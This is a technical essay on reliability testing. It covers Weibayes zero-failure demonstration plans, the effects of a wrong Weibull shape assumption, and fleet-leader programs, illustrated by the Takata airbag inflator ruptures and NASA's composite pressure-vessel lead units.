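The 1983 handbook applies Weibayes to a compressor case, part of the engine's outer casing, and the vanes inside it. Fifteen failures in service had given a β of about 5 and an η of about 2,130 hours. Three redesigned cases had run for 1,600, 2,900 and 3,100 hours without failing. With β at 5, the 63% lower bound on the new η is 3,468 hours. (The handbook gives 3,406 because it uses 3,000 hours for the third case.) At 90% confidence the bound is about 2,935 hours, well above the old 2,130, so the redesign is an improvement if β is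 right. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the two cases that ran longest, as the 1,600-hour case contributes only 2% of the sum. If one of the three had failed at the end of its run, the 90% bound would still have been about 2,640 hours. Abernethy and colleagues add that three cases cannot prove that the redesign has eliminated the failure.

Pratt & Whitney also used the method to decide how long parts already in service could safely keep running. Of the 978 pumps that fed fuel to a fighter engine's afterburner, three had failed, leaking fuel that could catch fire. The curve fitted to those failures had a β of 10 and implied 117 failures by then if every pump was at risk, so the engineers suspected a bad batch. The pumps that failed later had serial numbers close together. To cut costs, the supplier had changed how it made a plastic bearing cage, which left the plastic less dense. Alcohol,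 which the Air Force added to the fuel to prevent icing, soaked into the plastic and made it swell. The engineers recommended replacing every pump in the batch that had run more than 175 hours, and no more failed in service. With 24 failures or near-failures on record, the estimate of β had fallen from 10 to 4.6.

Two other batches had run longer without a failure, but inspectors found the same swelling, to a lesser degree, in some of their pumps. There were too few spares to replace these pumps at once. Using β = 4.6 from the bad batch, the engineers calculated that the other pumps at 700 hours would carry the same risk as a bad pump at 175 hours, which was less than 1%. As the pumps kept running without failures, the 700-hour bound rose, eventually passing the 1,000 hours at which they were due for overhaul anyway. Many pumps therefore stayed in service for their full life.

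That decision relied on a bound with 50% confidence, which the company called Weibest and which uses a divisor of 0.693. That confidence level is low for a failure that had caused fires in flight. At 90% confidence, the same record would have given about 540 hours instead of 700.

### When β is wrong

The six-unit plan in Luko and Neubauer's example depends on β being 2. If the failures are random, with β = 1, a unit that runs for two lives counts as two units instead of four. Six units without a failure then demonstrate a reliability of 0.1^(1/12), or 0.83, instead of 0.90. A part with exactly 90% reliability would also pass the test 28% of the time instead of 8%.

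The next table shows the reliability that three failure-free tests demonstrate at 90% confidence for different true values of β. The planner sized the first test with β = 2 and the third with β = 3.

| True β | 6 units, twice the required life | 22 units, the required life | 175 units, half the required life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
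| 4 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

If the units run longer than the required life, assuming too high a β overstates what the test shows, and if they run for less than the required life, assuming too low a β does. A wrong β does not affect the result only when the test lasts exactly the required life.

Estimates of β from a few failures tend to be too high, as the simulation and the fuel pumps both showed. When a test runs past the required life, an overestimate makes the parts seem more reliable than the test has shown. If the true β in the combustor test were 2 instead of 3, the ten combustors that ran without cracking would demonstrate a reliability of 97.2%, not 99%, so nearly three times as many combustors could crack as the goal allowed. For lead units that have not yet reached the required life, an overestimate only makes the engineer ask for more units than necessary.

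Assuming random failures (β = 1) has the opposite effect. ASTM describes this assumption as common practice for approving new products and calls it conservative, because a test planned for random failures needs more units or more time than one planned for wear-out. This is true only if the test runs past the required life. At half the required life, a plan that assumes β = 1 calls for 44 units, but if β is really 3, testing those units demonstrates a reliability of 0.66 instead of 0.90. In ASTM's sample sizes for a test that allows one failure, β = 1 requires more units than β = 3 at twice the required life (19 versus 6) but fewer at half the required life (75 versus 296).

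This 2021 guide, which ASTM still lists as an active standard, requires the planner to assume either one β or a range. In one of its examples, 99% of units must survive 500 cycles, at 95% confidence, the test can run to 1,000 cycles, and the planner expects β to be between 2 and 4. The plan needs 75 units if β is 2, 38 if it is 3 and 19 if it is 4, and ASTM suggests 38 as a possible compromise. But if β is actually 2, a test of 38 units with no failures shows a reliability of only 98%, so the failure rate could be about twice what the specification allows. A planner who cannot rule out β = 2 should test 75 units.

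Abernethy and colleagues point out that engineers can check the assumed β only if some units run to failure, so a zero-failure test cannot show that β is wrong. They also warn that a redesign may introduce a new failure mode, which a Weibayes test may miss. The new mode will have its own β, and a plan sized for the old β may be far too small.

### Good parts that fail the test

A zero-failure test also rejects many good parts, as the first section showed for random failures. The Weibull curve gives the general rule. If a part's true life is k times the required life, its chance of passing is

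(1 − C)^(1/k^β)

The chance of passing rises with k, and rises faster when β is high. In a test at 90% confidence, a part that lasts twice as long as required passes 32% of the time if β is 1 and 75% of the time if β is 3.

*Example of Demonstration Test Plan*, from the statistics software company Minitab, describes a tractor whose transmissions fail early because of a ball bearing. The bearing's lifetimes follow a Weibull curve with β = 1.3 and η = 1,000 hours. The engineers want to show with 95% confidence that a redesigned bearing has an η above 1,000 hours. They have three to test, and each must run for 999 hours without failing. A redesign with an η of 4,000 hours passes this test only about 61% of the time. With an η of 10,000 hours, the formula gives 86%.

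A company that runs this test would reject a fourfold improvement about four times in ten. This is partly because β is low, so lifetimes vary so much that even a long-lived design produces some early failures.

In an example from the 1983 handbook, β is 2.5 and 14 units run for 1,000 hours each to show that η is at least 2,000 hours. A design with an η of 4,000 hours passes 65% of the time. The engineers could lower the requirement to 1,250 hours, which takes five units and raises the chance of passing to about 88%, but the test proves less. They could also run a larger test and allow some failures.

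### Allowing one or two failures

If the test lasts for the required life, it takes 22 units with no failures to show 90% reliability at 90% confidence. ASTM gives 38 units if one may fail and 52 if two may. If the units run for twice the required life and the Weibull shape parameter β is 2, the three plans need 6, 10 and 14 units. A part that just meets the requirement has about the same chance of passing under all three plans, but a better part's chance of passing differs greatly between them.

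| Plan | Part that just meets the requirement | Part with twice the required life | Part with three times the required life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures among 6 | passes 8% of the time | 53% | 76% |
| At most 1 among 10 | 9% | 74% | 93% |
| At most 2 among 14 | 9% | 84% | 98% |

The planner can limit both the chance of accepting a part that is too weak and the chance of rejecting a good one, then find the smallest test that meets both limits. In the earlier example, suppose a design with an η of 4,000 hours must pass at least 90% of the time, and one with an η of 2,000 hours at most 10% of the time. The test then needs 32 units instead of 14, running for 1,000 hours, with up to two failures allowed. Whether the 18 extra units are worth it depends on what rejecting a good design would cost.

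Engineers have to choose the number of allowed failures before the test. Suppose they plan for 22 units with no failures, see one fail, and then add 16 units so that the result looks like a pass on the 38-unit plan. A part with exactly 90% reliability now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 10% to 14%. The Air Force's F-15 rule also added aircraft after a single flaw, but its designers had fixed the second sample in advance, so they could include it in the calculation.

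ReliaSoft's *Design of Reliability Tests*, the documentation for another reliability program, advises against adding units to a test that the product has already failed. It recommends running some or all of the remaining units until they fail and analysing the lifetimes. This takes longer, but it lets the engineers estimate β from the part itself, which they cannot do from a test with no failures.

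## Takata airbag inflators: a defect that takes years to appear

Running a part past its required life on a test stand works if use wears the part out. An airbag inflator, the device that fills the bag with gas, sits idle in a car for years and then works once, for a fraction of a second. It ages through heat, humidity and time, so engineers cannot age it by running it harder. Takata, a Japanese company that supplied at least ten carmakers, sold millions of inflators whose propellant slowly broke down in hot, damp places. When a crash set them off, some burst and threw pieces of steel at the people in the car.

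The *Fact Sheet* (2016) from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counted 10 deaths and more than 100 serious injuries by May 2016. Four months later, The Japan Times' *U.S. road safety body says hundreds of recalled Takata air bag parts* (2016) put the deaths worldwide at up to 15 and called the recall the biggest in the industry's history. Four recalls in 2015 alone covered about 23 million inflators in US cars, according to the *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016), written for ten carmakers by the rocket maker Orbital ATK. In May 2016 NHTSA extended the recalls, in stages to the end of 2019, to every front airbag inflator that used this propellant without a drying agent. Takata had counted about 32 million passenger-side inflators of this kind not yet under recall.

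### How the propellant aged

An inflator is a steel canister that holds tablets or wafers of propellant. Takata's main propellant contained ammonium nitrate, which absorbs water easily. The mechanism described below comes from *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D*, a 2016 review by a chemist whom NHTSA hired to check the work of several laboratories.

Moist air seeps into the canister over several years, past a rubber ring, the igniter and the tape over the nozzles. At first the booster, a second propellant that lights the main one, absorbs most of the water and protects the main propellant. But when the inflator gets hot, the booster releases water into the main propellant, and the water moves back as the car cools. Takata (2016) estimated that the direction switches at roughly 50 to 65°C. Over thousands of daily heating and cooling cycles, small nitrate grains dissolve and large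 ones grow, which leaves pores in the main propellant wafer.

When the airbag fires, hot gas enters the pores in the degraded propellant, which burns throughout at once instead of layer by layer. Pressure peaks at about 40 megapascals in a sound inflator but reaches 80 to 100 in a badly degraded one, bursting the canister.

The damage barely affects performance until it passes a threshold. When Takata fired returned inflators, the peak pressure stayed normal as the damage grew, drifting slightly downwards, and then rose sharply. An inflator fired after five years might therefore perform as well as a new one, or seem a little better.

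### Why new inflators passed

As far as Blomquist could tell, the inflators that burst from ageing had met every specification and passed every acceptance test when they were new. Takata tested the seals with helium, which finds leaks driven by pressure. But most of the water came in by diffusion, which needs only a difference in humidity between the outside and inside air.

Carmakers also required a test meant to age the propellant in heat and humidity, but one run moved only about a fortieth as much water into the inflator as years in a car did. The test dried the propellant, because the hot phase of the temperature cycles drove water out and the cold phase drew in cold air, which holds very little water. Takata's *Report of TK Holdings Inc. Pursuant to Paragraph 33.a* (2016), the company's history of the case for NHTSA, concludes that these tests are of no use for predicting how long an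 inflator will last.

For this defect, the detection probability of the tests on new inflators was close to zero, so a larger sample would not have helped.

Watching cars on the road reveals little about their inflators, because an inflator shows whether it is sound only when it fires. Takata estimated that about 0.5% of airbags deploy each year, so a carmaker following 1,000 lead cars would have seen about five deployments a year. Even at the average rupture rate that Takata later found in its most humid zone, the chance of a rupture among those five would have been 3%. To learn much from a lead group this size, engineers have to remove the inflators and fire them, and each inflator can be fired only once.

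Because deployments were rare, the average rupture rate could also be misleading. In December 2014 Takata argued against a nationwide recall of certain driver's-side inflators. It estimated that about 320,000 of 8 million inflators, with an average age of eight years, had deployed. Two were known to have ruptured, a rate of about six in a million. But most of those deployments happened when the inflators were too young to burst. If all 8 million had been exactly eight years old, only 40,000 deployments would have come after the age of seven, which is about the youngest age at which ageing has caused a rupture. Two in 40,000 is eight times Takata's rate, and the rate would keep rising as the inflators aged.

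### The oldest cars in the hottest places

The recalls gave Takata a supply of old inflators to test. By May 2016 it had fired about 245,000, and 660 of them (0.27%) had ruptured. Takata had divided the United States into four zones by humidity. The last column of the table gives the number of inflators of this age that engineers must fire for a 95% chance of at least one rupture.

| Zone | Returned inflators that ruptured | Number to fire |
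|---|---|---|
| 1 (most humid) | 0.58% | about 520 |
| 2 | 0.056% | about 5,300 |
| 3 | 0.033% | about 9,100 |
| 4 (least humid) | none | unknown |

The zones are approximate because Takata recorded where each car was serviced, not where it had spent its life. One early rupture happened in Maryland, in a car that had spent eight years in Florida. No Zone 4 inflators ruptured in testing, but Zone 4 accounts for 1.8% of the ruptures on US roads in Takata's count, which leaves out one driver's-side model with a known production fault. The percentages are consistent with a single Zone 4 rupture out of 56.

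Age mattered as much as climate. The youngest inflator to burst from ageing was between seven and seven and a half years old, and most of those that burst were more than ten. Takata's tests alone could not have established this, because 99% of the inflators it fired were over eight years old, but ruptures in real crashes don't have that bias and show the same pattern. In 2015 Fraunhofer, a German research institute that worked for Takata, examined 20 inflators from south Florida, all of one type and from the worst-affected car model. Wafers made in 2002 burned faster than new ones about 80% of the time. Those made in 2004 did so 30% of the time, and none made in 2006 or later did.

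Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Honda, modelled how long the propellant takes to reach the danger threshold in different cities. The model gave 8.3 years for Miami, 12.6 for Washington and 19.1 for Denver. Blomquist found the model reasonable because it matched the returned inflators of the type that ruptured most often, which began to rupture in their ninth year in the humid region. He thought it needed more work before anyone used it to compare car models. NHTSA used the model to group the states into three zones, where the risk begins after 6 to 9 years, 10 to 15 years, and 15 years or more.

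Rupture rates could also differ widely within a single state. For one type of inflator in one car model, Orbital ATK reports that 45 of 544 inflators from Miami-Dade County ruptured (8.3%), against 3 of 192 from Duval County in northern Florida (1.6%). Engineers would have needed to fire 35 inflators from Miami-Dade to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one rupture, compared with about 5,300 from zone 2 as a whole.

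The car model also mattered, probably because some dashboards get hotter than others. Inflators of one design ruptured in 188 of 6,452 tests when they came from one model and in none of 9,264 when they came from another. At the first model's rate, the second would have had about 270 ruptures. The inflators' ages may explain part of the gap. Even so, a lead group made up only of the second model would have had no ruptures while people were dying in the first.

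The oldest cars in south Florida, among the models that ran hottest, were in effect the fleet leaders, though nobody had chosen them as such. In late 2014 it was still disputed whether other cars would develop the same problem, and Takata held that these cars were a separate group. It had tested more than a thousand inflators, and none from outside the most humid region had ruptured. But even if a thousand of them had come from zone 2, there was a 57% chance of seeing no ruptures at the rate Takata later found there. In 2016 NHTSA concluded that every inflator of this kind would eventually become dangerous, which meant that cars in Denver would develop the same problem as cars in Miami, but years later.

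### How far ahead the leaders must be

An engineer who wants to plan such a group, instead of getting one by accident, needs to know how old the lead units will be when the first of them fails and how many other units will have failed by then.

With n leaders, the chance of at least one failure by age t is 1 − exp(−n(t/η)^β), where β and η are the shape and characteristic life of the Weibull curve. Setting this equal to a chosen probability C and solving for t gives the age by which the warning has come:

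t = η(−ln(1 − C)/n)^(1/β)

If the other N units run L hours behind the leaders, they have reached age t − L at that moment. The expected number of failures among them is then

N(1 − exp(−((t − L)/η)^β))

In an invented example, a part has a Weibull η of 20,000 hours and a β of 4, so it wears out fairly steeply, and the fleet has 500 units. With five lead units, there is a 90% chance that at least one has failed by 20,000 × (−ln(0.1)/5)^(1/4), or about 16,500 hours. A fleet 4,000 hours behind the lead units is then at about 12,500 hours and has already had about 70 failures. If the fleet is 10,000 hours behind, it has had 5 or 6.

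Fifty lead units give the warning by about 9,300 hours, when a fleet 4,000 hours behind them has had only 2 or 3 failures. The table gives the expected number of fleet failures for other combinations.

| Leaders | Warning by | 2,000 hours behind | 4,000 behind | 6,000 behind | 10,000 behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16,500 hours | 120 | 70 | 36 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 13,900 | 58 | 29 | 12 | 0.7 |
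| 20 | 11,600 | 26 | 11 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 9,300 | 9 | 2.4 | 0.4 | not yet in service |

These figures are conservative, because the warning comes sooner 90% of the time. Half the time, the first of five lead units fails before 12,200 hours, when a fleet 4,000 hours behind has had at most about 14 failures.

Unlike the break-even ratio in the first section, this calculation depends on η, which nobody knows for a new design. If η is really 40,000 hours, the warning from five leaders with the same 4,000-hour lead comes after about 120 fleet failures instead of 70. If η is 10,000 hours, it comes after only about 16. A fixed lead helps less with a slower defect, so a lead that is long enough for a pump seal may be useless for propellant that takes ten years to degrade.

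The formula also assumes that someone notices each failure at once. An inflator has failed once it would burst if fired, but nobody sees this until it fires. A planned group would therefore need enough inflators to fire a different batch at each age.

### More leaders or a longer lead

The number of fleet failures depends on the fleet's age at the warning, t − L. Adding leaders reduces t and a longer lead increases L, and an hour gained either way has the same effect. The engineer can therefore ask how many hours each extra leader takes off t.

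In the example, going from five leaders to six brings the warning forward by about 730 hours, while going from 50 to 51 brings it forward by only 46. Increasing the group from 5 to 50 gains 7,200 hours in all, so the 45 extra leaders have the same effect as 7,200 more hours of lead. Whether they are worth adding depends on the cost of a unit and the cost of holding back the fleet, but the first few additions are usually the least expensive way to gain time.

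The steeper the wear-out curve, the less it helps to add lead units. Doubling the group divides the warning age by 2^(1/β), which cuts it by half if β is 1, by 29% if β is 2 and by 16% if β is 4. At a β of 10, which Pratt & Whitney's engineers first estimated for their leaking fuel pumps, the reduction is only 7%. If nearly all units fail at about the same age, fifty lead units give hardly more notice than five, and the engineer has to get the lead units further ahead of the rest.

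The extreme case is a defect that cannot cause a failure before some minimum age t₀. The warning formula then becomes t₀ + η(−ln(1 − C)/n)^(1/β), with η now counted from t₀, and extra lead units can shorten only the second term. The data on Takata's ageing ruptures suggest a minimum of about seven years. If Takata had set aside ten thousand inflators in Miami, probably none would have burst before that age, and carmakers would have kept fitting the same design in the meantime. Protecting those later cars would have required a lead of years.

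Engineers can avoid part of this delay by measuring the damage instead of waiting for the failure. The wafers in Takata's passenger inflators swelled well before the pressure rose, and a CT scan could measure the swelling without opening the canister. This gives an earlier warning and requires fewer lead units, because a change that shows in most old inflators is far easier to detect than a rupture in one out of two hundred. It works only if engineers know what to measure, and Takata's didn't know until ruptures had led them to the cause.

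### Time to find the cause and repair the fleet

The warning is only the start. Engineers still have to find the cause, design a replacement, make enough of them and fit them, and the fleet keeps ageing while they do. If this takes r hours and every unit stays in service until the end, the expected number of failures is

N(1 − exp(−((t − L + r)/η)^β))

If r is 3,000 hours in the invented example, the fleet 4,000 hours behind 50 leaders ends with about 14 failures, up from 2 or 3 at the time of the warning. With five leaders, the number rises from 70 to about 150. If the engineer can accept at most k failures, the lead has to be

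L = t + r − η(−ln(1 − k/N))^(1/β)

The last term is the age at which the fleet would reach k failures. For five failures among 500 units, it is about 6,300 hours. The required lead is then about 13,100 hours with five leaders and 5,900 with 50. Every hour of repair time adds an hour to the lead, however many leaders there are. Replacing the oldest units first reduces the number of failures. A fleet that can stop when the warning comes doesn't need the allowance for repair time, but nobody could take tens of millions of cars off the road.

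The warning of wear-out came late at Takata partly because several early inflators with production faults had already burst in the 2000s. When passenger-side inflators began to burst, Takata's engineers looked for faults in the factory, such as a press that had compacted the wafers too lightly, or propellant left out in damp air over a weekend. One of the company's US engineers rejected both explanations in March 2013. He thought that production records contradicted the damp-air explanation. He also pointed out that almost none of the low-density wafers he had examined from returned inflators were underweight, so a wafer could pass the press's automatic check and still turn out low in density years later. He refused to help present the explanations to a customer. The company still limited the April 2013 recall to inflators made before November 2002. In August 2013 an inflator made in January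 2005 burst in Florida, and none of the previous explanations could account for it. Abernethy's warning about plotting several failure modes together applies here, since early ruptures from production faults hid the start of wear-out.

Takata tentatively attributed the ruptures to long exposure to humidity in May 2014 and gave carmakers a fuller account in March 2015. Staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee complained that the company still could not name a root cause after eight deaths and more than ten years of ruptures. NHTSA accepted the explanation in May 2016, almost three years after the Florida rupture. Replacement parts were also scarce, and by December 2014 Takata had shipped about 11% of the driver's airbag kits and 17% of the passenger airbag kits that carmakers needed.

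NHTSA set the end of 2017 as the target for replacing the inflators in the three highest-priority groups of cars, and the end of 2019 for the fourth group, which had no permanent replacement available yet. These targets were about 4.4 and 6.4 years after August 2013. Exponent's model puts Washington 4.3 years behind Miami, so for cars built in the same year, the warning from Miami would have come just about in time for Washington on the faster schedule and too late on the slower one. Denver, 10.8 years behind Miami, would have had enough time on either.

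Cars in the fourth group could get a new inflator of the same defective design as a stopgap, because a new inflator takes six years or more to become dangerous, even in Florida. The replacement makes that car's inflator one of the newest in the fleet, which gives the time that the lead group had not provided.

### The inflators that came after

Takata's later inflators contain a drying agent, and many also use a modified propellant. Northrop Grumman, which had taken over Orbital ATK, studied them for the same carmakers. At that time, the inflators with both changes had been on the road for only 6 to 10 years and had no known ruptures from ageing. Its *Predictive Aging Model Final Report* warns that clear trends would not have emerged by then. Takata had estimated in 2016 that the drying agent would take 12.5 years to fill with water in the worst conditions, and up to 35 in milder ones. Lead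 units that are ten years old have therefore not reached the age at which this protection could run out.

The physical evidence is also mixed. According to NHTSA's published test results, the newer propellant in inflators from Honda cars had not begun to swell. But in the laboratory, harsh heat cycles eventually degraded newer-type inflators until one burst.

Northrop Grumman saw no immediate threat, and its model predicted no harmful ageing for more than 30 years in most combinations of climate, vehicle and use. It still recommended that the carmakers monitor a modest number of the newer inflators in the hottest cars and climates. These inflators would be a planned lead group. Engineers could detect ageing without waiting for one to burst, because the propellant's density falls before the risk of rupture becomes significant, and they can measure density in every inflator they collect.

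## NASA pressure vessels: warning in time without false alarms

Carmakers tried to age Takata's inflators faster in the laboratory, but their test dried the propellant instead of dampening it. NASA's engineers had a better way to speed up a slow failure in spacecraft gas tanks, because the fibre around these tanks breaks sooner under a higher load. They could use a few tanks as lead units by keeping them on the ground at a higher pressure than the ones in flight.

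The tanks are composite overwrapped pressure vessels, in which a thin metal liner holds the gas and a thick wrap of fibre and epoxy resin around it carries most of the load. Each Space Shuttle had 24 of them, wrapped in Kevlar, holding helium and nitrogen at up to 5,000 pounds per square inch (psi). They weighed 752 pounds less than metal tanks would have, according to Kezirian, Johnson and Phoenix in *Composite Overwrapped Pressure Vessels (COPV)*.

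Under a steady load, the wrap can last for years and then burst without warning, at a pressure well below its original strength. Engineers call this stress rupture. A burst in flight would probably destroy the spacecraft. The Shuttle's designers at first thought the wrap was strong enough to rule out stress rupture.

The chance that any of a spacecraft's pressure vessels bursts may need to be as low as one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about three million trials without a failure. Lead units can more easily reveal that the vessels are far worse than the designers calculated, for example because the factory used bad fibre. A lead unit should burst long before any flight vessel if the fleet has such a flaw, but none should burst if the fleet is sound, because a false alarm would start a long, expensive and probably inconclusive investigation. Raising the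 pressure in the lead units makes both true and false alarms more likely. Murthy and Phoenix (2009), in *Designing of a Fleet-Leader Program for Carbon Composite Overwrapped Pressure Vessels*, worked out how to choose the pressure and the number of lead units.

### How load shortens life

The load on a vessel is its stress ratio, S: the stress in the fibre at operating pressure divided by the stress at which the vessel bursts in a quick test. Lifetimes at a given stress ratio follow a Weibull curve with shape β, and the characteristic life η depends on S through a power law:

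η = t_ref / S^ρ

Here t_ref is the characteristic life at a stress ratio of 1, roughly an hour in most of the examples below, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly life depends on stress. If ρ is 24, as in the Kevlar example, a 10% increase in stress cuts life to about a tenth. Putting η from this law into the Weibull formula from the first section gives the chance that at least one vessel in a group bursts by a given time.

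If flight vessels spend most of their time at low pressure, engineers can age lead units faster by keeping them at full flight pressure, and they don't need the power law. Murthy and Phoenix treat the harder case of flight vessels that are always under pressure.

### Ten lead units for four Kevlar vessels

In Murthy and Phoenix's first example, four Kevlar vessels must last ten years with at most a one-in-a-million chance that any of them bursts. The engineers would act only if that chance rose to one in a thousand, because replacing vessels costs money and carries its own risks. Murthy and Phoenix want engineers to set this threshold before the test starts, since a decision made after a lead unit bursts is less likely to be objective.

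For sound vessels, ρ is 24, β is 1.67 and t_ref is 1.3 hours. The one-in-a-million limit allows a stress ratio of 0.430 in flight, which gives each vessel a characteristic life of about 93,000 years. If the engineers test ten lead units for the same ten years and accept a 1% chance of a false alarm, they can run those units at a stress ratio of 0.529, which cuts the units' characteristic life to about 640 years.

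Suppose the factory mishandled the fibre or the wrap, so that ρ is really 19, β is 1.79 and t_ref is 0.95 hours. The characteristic life falls to about 1,000 years for the flight vessels and 19 years for the lead units. The four flight vessels have about a 0.1% chance of a burst in ten years, the threshold for action. The ten lead units have a 95.6% chance of at least one burst, so they miss the flaw about one time in 23.

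If the engineers accept a 1.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of a true alarm rises to 98.8%. To do this, they need to raise the lead units' stress ratio by only about 1%, from 0.529 to 0.534. An error of about 1% in measuring the vessels' strength would affect these chances just as much.

A different flaw, with ρ at 18, β at 2.22 and t_ref at 0.90 hours, poses about the same risk to the flight vessels, but the lead units are almost certain to reveal it. The chance that at least one lead unit has burst does not reach 50% until about three years, when the chance that a flight vessel has already burst is about 1 in 14,000. The table gives the chance of at least one lead-unit burst by each date, and includes a carbon-fibre example.

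| Flawed vessels | 1 day | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevlar, ρ falls from 24 to 19 | under 0.01% | 5% | 30% | 96% |
| Kevlar, ρ falls from 24 to 18 | under 0.01% | 6% | 51% | over 99.9% |
| Carbon, ρ falls from 120 to 80 | 6% | 20% | 25% | 31% |

Adding lead units helps very little by Murthy and Phoenix's own formulas, although they advise it for engineers who want an earlier warning, or a better chance of one without more false alarms. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1%, a larger group must run at a lower stress, which cancels most of the gain. When ρ falls to 19, it takes about 100 lead units instead of 10 to reach 98.8% at a 1% false-alarm rate. When ρ falls to 18, extra lead units make no difference. Adding ten more without lowering the stress would bring the three-year warning forward to about 2.2 years, but it would also double the chance of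 a false alarm. A larger group at a lower stress does run closer to flight conditions, so the result depends less on the power law.

### Why the same design fails for carbon

Carbon fibre has largely replaced Kevlar because it is much less prone to stress rupture. Murthy and Phoenix repeat the example with four carbon flight vessels, ten lead units, ten years and a 1% false-alarm chance. Sound vessels have a β of 0.25, so their hazard rate falls steeply with age. The flight vessels run at a stress ratio of 0.548 and the lead units at 0.723. If the fibre is flawed, with ρ at 80 instead of 120 and β at 0.225, the flight vessels again have a 0.1% chance of a burst, but the lead units have only a 31% chance of revealing the flaw.

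Waiting longer barely helps, because most lead units that ever burst do so early. Doubling the test from 10 to 20 years raises the chance of detection from 31% to 35%, and reaching 95% would take more than 100,000 years. With the first Kevlar flaw, by contrast, doubling the test would raise the chance from 95.6% to over 99.99%.

The falling hazard only partly explains the 31%. The flaw also makes the vessels less sensitive to stress. A vessel's chance of bursting is roughly proportional to the stress ratio raised to the power α, where α is ρ times β. In the carbon example, α is 30 for sound vessels and 18 for flawed ones. Raising the stress ratio from 0.548 to 0.723 therefore makes a sound vessel about 4,000 times as likely to burst, but a flawed one only about 145 times. Ten lead units are 2.5 times as many as four flight vessels, so if flawed they will have about 0.00103 × 2.5 × 145, or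 0.37, bursts on average, which gives a 31% chance of at least one.

| Vessels | α if sound | α if flawed | Increase in a flawed vessel's risk at the lead units' stress | Chance of a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevlar, ρ falls to 18 | 40 | 40 | 4,000 times | over 99.9% |
| Kevlar, ρ falls to 19 | 40 | 34 | 1,150 times | 96% |
| Carbon, ρ falls to 80 | 30 | 18 | 145 times | 31% |

If the flaw had left α at 30, the carbon lead units would have been almost certain to reveal it within ten years, despite the falling hazard. With a low β, the engineers cannot make up for a weak response to stress by waiting. Adding lead units is not practical either, since it would take about 1,800 of them to reach 95%.

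The engineers could instead raise the lead units' stress ratio to 0.789. The chance of a true alarm then rises to 84%, but the chance of a false alarm rises to about one in seven. That ratio is also above the usual range of 0.65 to 0.75 for a proof test, the brief overpressure that every vessel must survive before use. Proof tests above 0.70 can break fibres, so at 0.789 the lead units may no longer be comparable to the flight vessels.

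When the hazard falls over time, the warning may also come too late. If the flight vessels in this example are flawed, about 60% of their ten-year risk comes in the first year. Lead units that start on the same day as the flight vessels can do little to reduce that first-year risk, even if a lead unit bursts early.

### Twenty vessels on a new spacecraft

The third example is a design for Constellation, NASA's planned successor to the Shuttle at the time. A spacecraft carries 20 carbon vessels at a stress ratio of 0.5 for a year. Murthy and Phoenix vary the number of lead units from 10 to 80. If engineers accept a 2% chance of a false alarm, they need at least 20 lead units, at a stress ratio of about 0.6, to have a 95% chance of detecting the flaw. If they accept only a 1% chance of a false alarm, they need at least 25.

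These numbers look much better than the 31% in the previous example, but the flaw is also much worse. In a sound fleet, the chance that any of the 20 vessels bursts within the year is about 1 in 7,000. Murthy and Phoenix estimate about 16% for a flawed fleet, though their formula gives 38% with the values they list. Either figure is more than a hundred times the one-in-a-thousand risk that the earlier lead units were meant to catch. The estimates for sound vessels rest on very limited fibre data.

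### What an alarm would mean

The two alarm rates also determine what engineers should believe afterwards. Suppose that one fleet in ten has the flaw.

| Design | Chance of a flaw if a lead unit bursts | Chance of a flaw if none bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Kevlar, ρ falls to 19, 1% false alarms | 91% | 0.5% |
| Carbon, 1% false alarms | 78% | 7% |
| Carbon, about 14% false alarms | about 40% | 2% |

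Ten years without a burst in the first carbon design lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 7%. At the higher stress, a record without bursts is stronger evidence that the fleet is sound, but a burst is more likely to come from a sound fleet than from a flawed one. Engineers who did not understand this could dismiss a real warning as bad luck. Murthy and Phoenix fear that managers would then keep degraded vessels in service, whether or not a lead unit had burst.

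### The Shuttle and Space Station lead units

NASA had been running lead units for years without such calculations. Murthy and Phoenix say the earlier choices of how many units to run, and at what pressure, were largely ad hoc and depended on the preferences of the engineer in charge.

Before the Shuttle first flew, NASA's Johnson Space Center put small Kevlar vessels under load, some at higher temperatures. According to Sutter, Jensen and colleagues, in *Material Issues in Space Shuttle Composite Overwrapped Pressure Vessels*, the test vessels had aluminium liners instead of titanium and did not directly represent any of the Shuttle's vessels. There were also too few to predict how long the flight vessels would last.

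The engineers had meant the lead units to carry a higher stress than the flight vessels. But when NASA measured the strength of the Shuttle's largest vessels, 40 inches across, they burst at a lower pressure than expected. Kezirian and colleagues give a stress ratio of 64% for the ones that supplied the manoeuvring engines and 53% for the others of that size, both higher than the lead units' ratio. If ρ is 24, even a vessel at 53% uses up its life only about a ninetieth as fast as one at 64%, so ten years on the ground at 53% would equal about six weeks at full pressure for one of the most heavily loaded flight vessels. The gap was smaller in practice because flight vessels were not always at full pressure, but the lead units' clean record no longer showed that the largest vessels were safe.

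In 2005 NASA estimated that the Shuttle flights up to the loss of Columbia in 2003 had carried a 1 in 5 chance of a catastrophic burst. Engineers then replaced the two riskiest vessels, cut the time the others spent at pressure and refined the model. NASASpaceflight's *NASA Reviews COPV Reliability Concerns for Final Program Flights* (2010) gives the resulting estimate for the remaining flights as 1 in 489, or 1 in 134 at 95% confidence.

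To check the model, NASA ran an accelerated test on a high-risk vessel that had flown on Atlantis. It lasted ten to a hundred times longer than engineers had originally estimated. With a β of 1.67, a vessel has practically no chance of surviving ten characteristic lives, so this one test was enough to show that the vessel's estimated life was far too short. The test is weaker evidence about the other vessels, because they had stretched by very different amounts in their original proof tests, and Kezirian and colleagues link greater stretching to higher stress in the inner fibres.

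The International Space Station's lead units were carbon vessels of several sizes. Engineers damaged them with impacts and then held them at slightly more than the usual load of the Station's own vessels. By 2009 they had gone more than nine years without a failure. This is reasonable evidence that the impact damage did not soon cause a burst at that load, but much weaker evidence about flaws in the fibre.

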